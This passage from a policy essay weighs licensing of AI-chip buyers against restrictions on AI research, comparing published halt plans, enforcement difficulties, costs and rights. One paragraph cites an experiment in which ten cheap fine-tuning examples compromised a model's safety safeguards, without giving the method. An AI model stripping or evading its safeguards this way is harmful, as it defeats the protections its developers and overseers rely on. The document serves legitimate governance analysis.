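where η is how much efficiency rises as technology improves, λ falls when researchers duplicate one another's work, and β is how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If r is above 1, doubling the total research done so far more than doubles the work that the same chips can do. Tadepalli's central estimate is 1.07, barely enough. His equivalent figure for capability is 3.45, and the self-sustaining acceleration occurs in 49% of his simulations. Uncertainty about efficiency progress matters more to the result than all his other inputs combined.

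The number of chips does not appear in the condition. In this model, a smaller fixed stock would delay the acceleration but not prevent it. However, Tadepalli counts only the chips that run AI researchers, not those needed to carry out their experiments and train their successors. If those become the bottleneck, a chip limit could do much more than his model suggests.

Developers can also instruct their models not to help with AI research. This would be far less intrusive than watching scientists, but it depends on the developer keeping control of the model. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which ten training examples, costing less than 20 cents, compromised a model's safeguards. A company could enforce the instruction on its own servers, but hardly on a downloaded copy.

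### What published plans would control

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight published plans and studies but left research bans to future work. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) covers both kinds of restriction. It assesses three earlier proposals: *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, *Keep the Future Human* by Aguirre, and *Superintelligence Strategy* by Hendrycks and colleagues. It also adds two new ones, called Last-minute Wake-up and Chip Production Moratorium. The table also includes Scher and colleagues' treaty.

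| Plan | Controls on chips | Controls on research and development |
|---|---|---|
| *A Narrow Path* | Licences from about 100 H100s and a ban above about 10,000 | Ban on AI systems that improve themselves |
| *Keep the Future Human* | Licences from about 1,000 H100s and a ban above about 100,000 | Stricter liability for autonomous, general and highly capable systems |
| *Superintelligence Strategy* | Export controls, backed by threats to sabotage dangerous projects | Secrecy for important algorithms |
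| Last-minute Wake-up | Emergency response, then strict limits on training | Ban on research that speeds up algorithmic progress |
| Chip Production Moratorium | Worldwide halt to the production of new AI chips | Optional |
| Scher and colleagues' treaty | Monitoring above 16 H100s | Ban or supervision, with monitoring of researchers |

All six plans control chips, and none relies on research restrictions alone. The first two come closest to an operating licence, with thresholds that depend on computing speed. Under the production moratorium, officials would only have to confirm that a small number of factories had stopped, without judging individual buyers. Barnett and colleagues think the moratorium might delay dangerous AI by decades even without controls on research. That seems optimistic if the faster estimates of algorithmic progress are right, because the chips already sold would keep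 getting more useful.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect chip plans to fail first at finding hidden computers. A site with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts and needs conspicuous cooling equipment. At 1,000 H100s, the cooling looks like that of a hospital or hotel, and 100 H100s fit in a shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million chips may have no traceable owner. If each were as fast as an H100, they would make 62,500 groups of 16. Most are probably in ordinary use, but enforcing the treaty would require finding them.

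Research controls face different obstacles. Barnett and colleagues rate the tracking of key researchers as technically ready, but they give a lower rating to defining which research to prohibit. Controls built into chips still lack working prototypes. A government could therefore start monitoring scientists before it could build reliable controls into chips, which is a good reason to set legal limits on that monitoring in advance.

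### The case against both

Opponents of both restrictions can argue that controls mostly drive AI work to places regulators don't monitor. Gomes makes this argument about openly released models. When people lose lawful access, he expects some of them to use unapproved tools, smuggled chips or foreign providers with looser rules. In one survey he cites, 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. Regulators would know less about the risky work, and law-abiding hospitals and universities would lose useful technology.

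He adds that restrictions fall hardest on poorer countries. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and 30 of those offer GPUs. Most countries can't train advanced models, so they depend on foreign companies or on models they can download. If a few governments also decided who could buy chips or do research, they could keep their advantage for decades. Chip controls also might not work, since DeepSeek produced a strong reasoning model in January 2025 despite American export controls.

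This is a serious case against low thresholds and broad research bans, which affect many harmless people and are hard to enforce. It is less persuasive against licensing very large clusters, because a company can't hide 100,000 chips as easily as an employee can hide using a chatbot on her phone. DeepSeek's success shows that controls did not prevent a capable model, but they may still have delayed it. Gomes does not oppose all controls. He favours hardware safeguards, and he thinks monitored cloud services with subsidised access could keep more activity where officials can audit it.

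### Which to use first

Barnett recommends steps that would keep later options open without halting AI. Governments would find out where chips are, keep chip-making equipment in few countries and require developers to report dangerous capabilities. He would also restrict small buyers' chip purchases and offer them cloud access instead. A university could still use 50 chips, but they would stay in a large data centre that inspectors could find. Relying on the cloud would increase the dependence that Gomes worries about, so a fair version would guarantee access through several competing providers, including some outside the United States and China.

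The next step would be to license large buyers and operators, with a threshold well below the level that officials consider dangerous. A tenfold margin would last about two years if algorithmic progress reduced the compute needed threefold a year, but only seven months if the reduction were 60-fold. Governments should therefore pay for better measurements of this progress before they decide how often to revise the threshold.

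Officials could then attach research conditions to the operating licence. A laboratory might need approval for any experiment above 10^22 FLOP that tests a new training method for general-purpose models. Seven of the eight innovations from 2024 in Barnett's list used more compute than that in total, though often in many separate experiments, so officials would have to add up the compute used in related runs. Theory, small experiments and publication would remain unrestricted. The cloud provider could help identify training runs. Ansari reports that software has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy, but nobody has tested it systematically against customers who try to disguise their work.

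Such conditions would miss the next invention on the scale of the Transformer if it were cheap to develop. Barnett thinks restraining AI for more than a few months would require some wider research restrictions. His conclusion holds if progress is near the top of his range of 3- to 60-fold a year. At the threefold rate, a chip limit with a reasonable margin could work for a few years without these wider restrictions. A government could use that time to prepare narrow restrictions on training across unmonitored sites and on AI systems that do research without supervision. Each restriction should expire unless the legislature renews it.

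A government that expected dangerous systems within months might reverse the order and supervise research before licensing chip buyers. Setting up a licensing agency takes time, whereas inspectors could start work fairly soon at the few dozen organisations that develop frontier AI. They would supervise only those laboratories, so the government would not need a general ban on research.

Combining the tools also combines their dangers, since officials who already favour some chip buyers could use research rules against the others. One body should issue the licences and another should decide which experiments need approval, and an independent court should hear appeals from both. The table compares the tools assuming that a government has taken these precautions.

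| | Licensing chip buyers | Restricting research | Combining them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Large training runs and large-scale use, but not small clusters or released models | New methods, including cheap ones, but not larger runs with existing methods | Larger runs and new methods, but still not released models |
| Detectability | Good above about 10,000 H100s and poor below 1,000 | Fair inside known laboratories and poor for small or secret groups | Better, because a secret group needs many chips to get the most from a new method |
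| Durability | Probably a few years, or months if methods improve very fast | Possibly longer while people do the research, but weak once AI systems can do it | Longest, if officials can also control AI systems that do research |
| Cost | Paperwork, delays and fewer chips for lawful users | Lost discoveries, including some in medicine and AI safety | Highest overall, but lower if research rules cover only large experiments |
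| Rights | Mainly property and commercial privacy | Speech, academic freedom and sometimes personal liberty | Close to licensing alone if theory and publication stay free |
| Political abuse | Favours for allies and delays for critics | Censorship or prosecution of critics | Most dangerous if one agency holds both powers |
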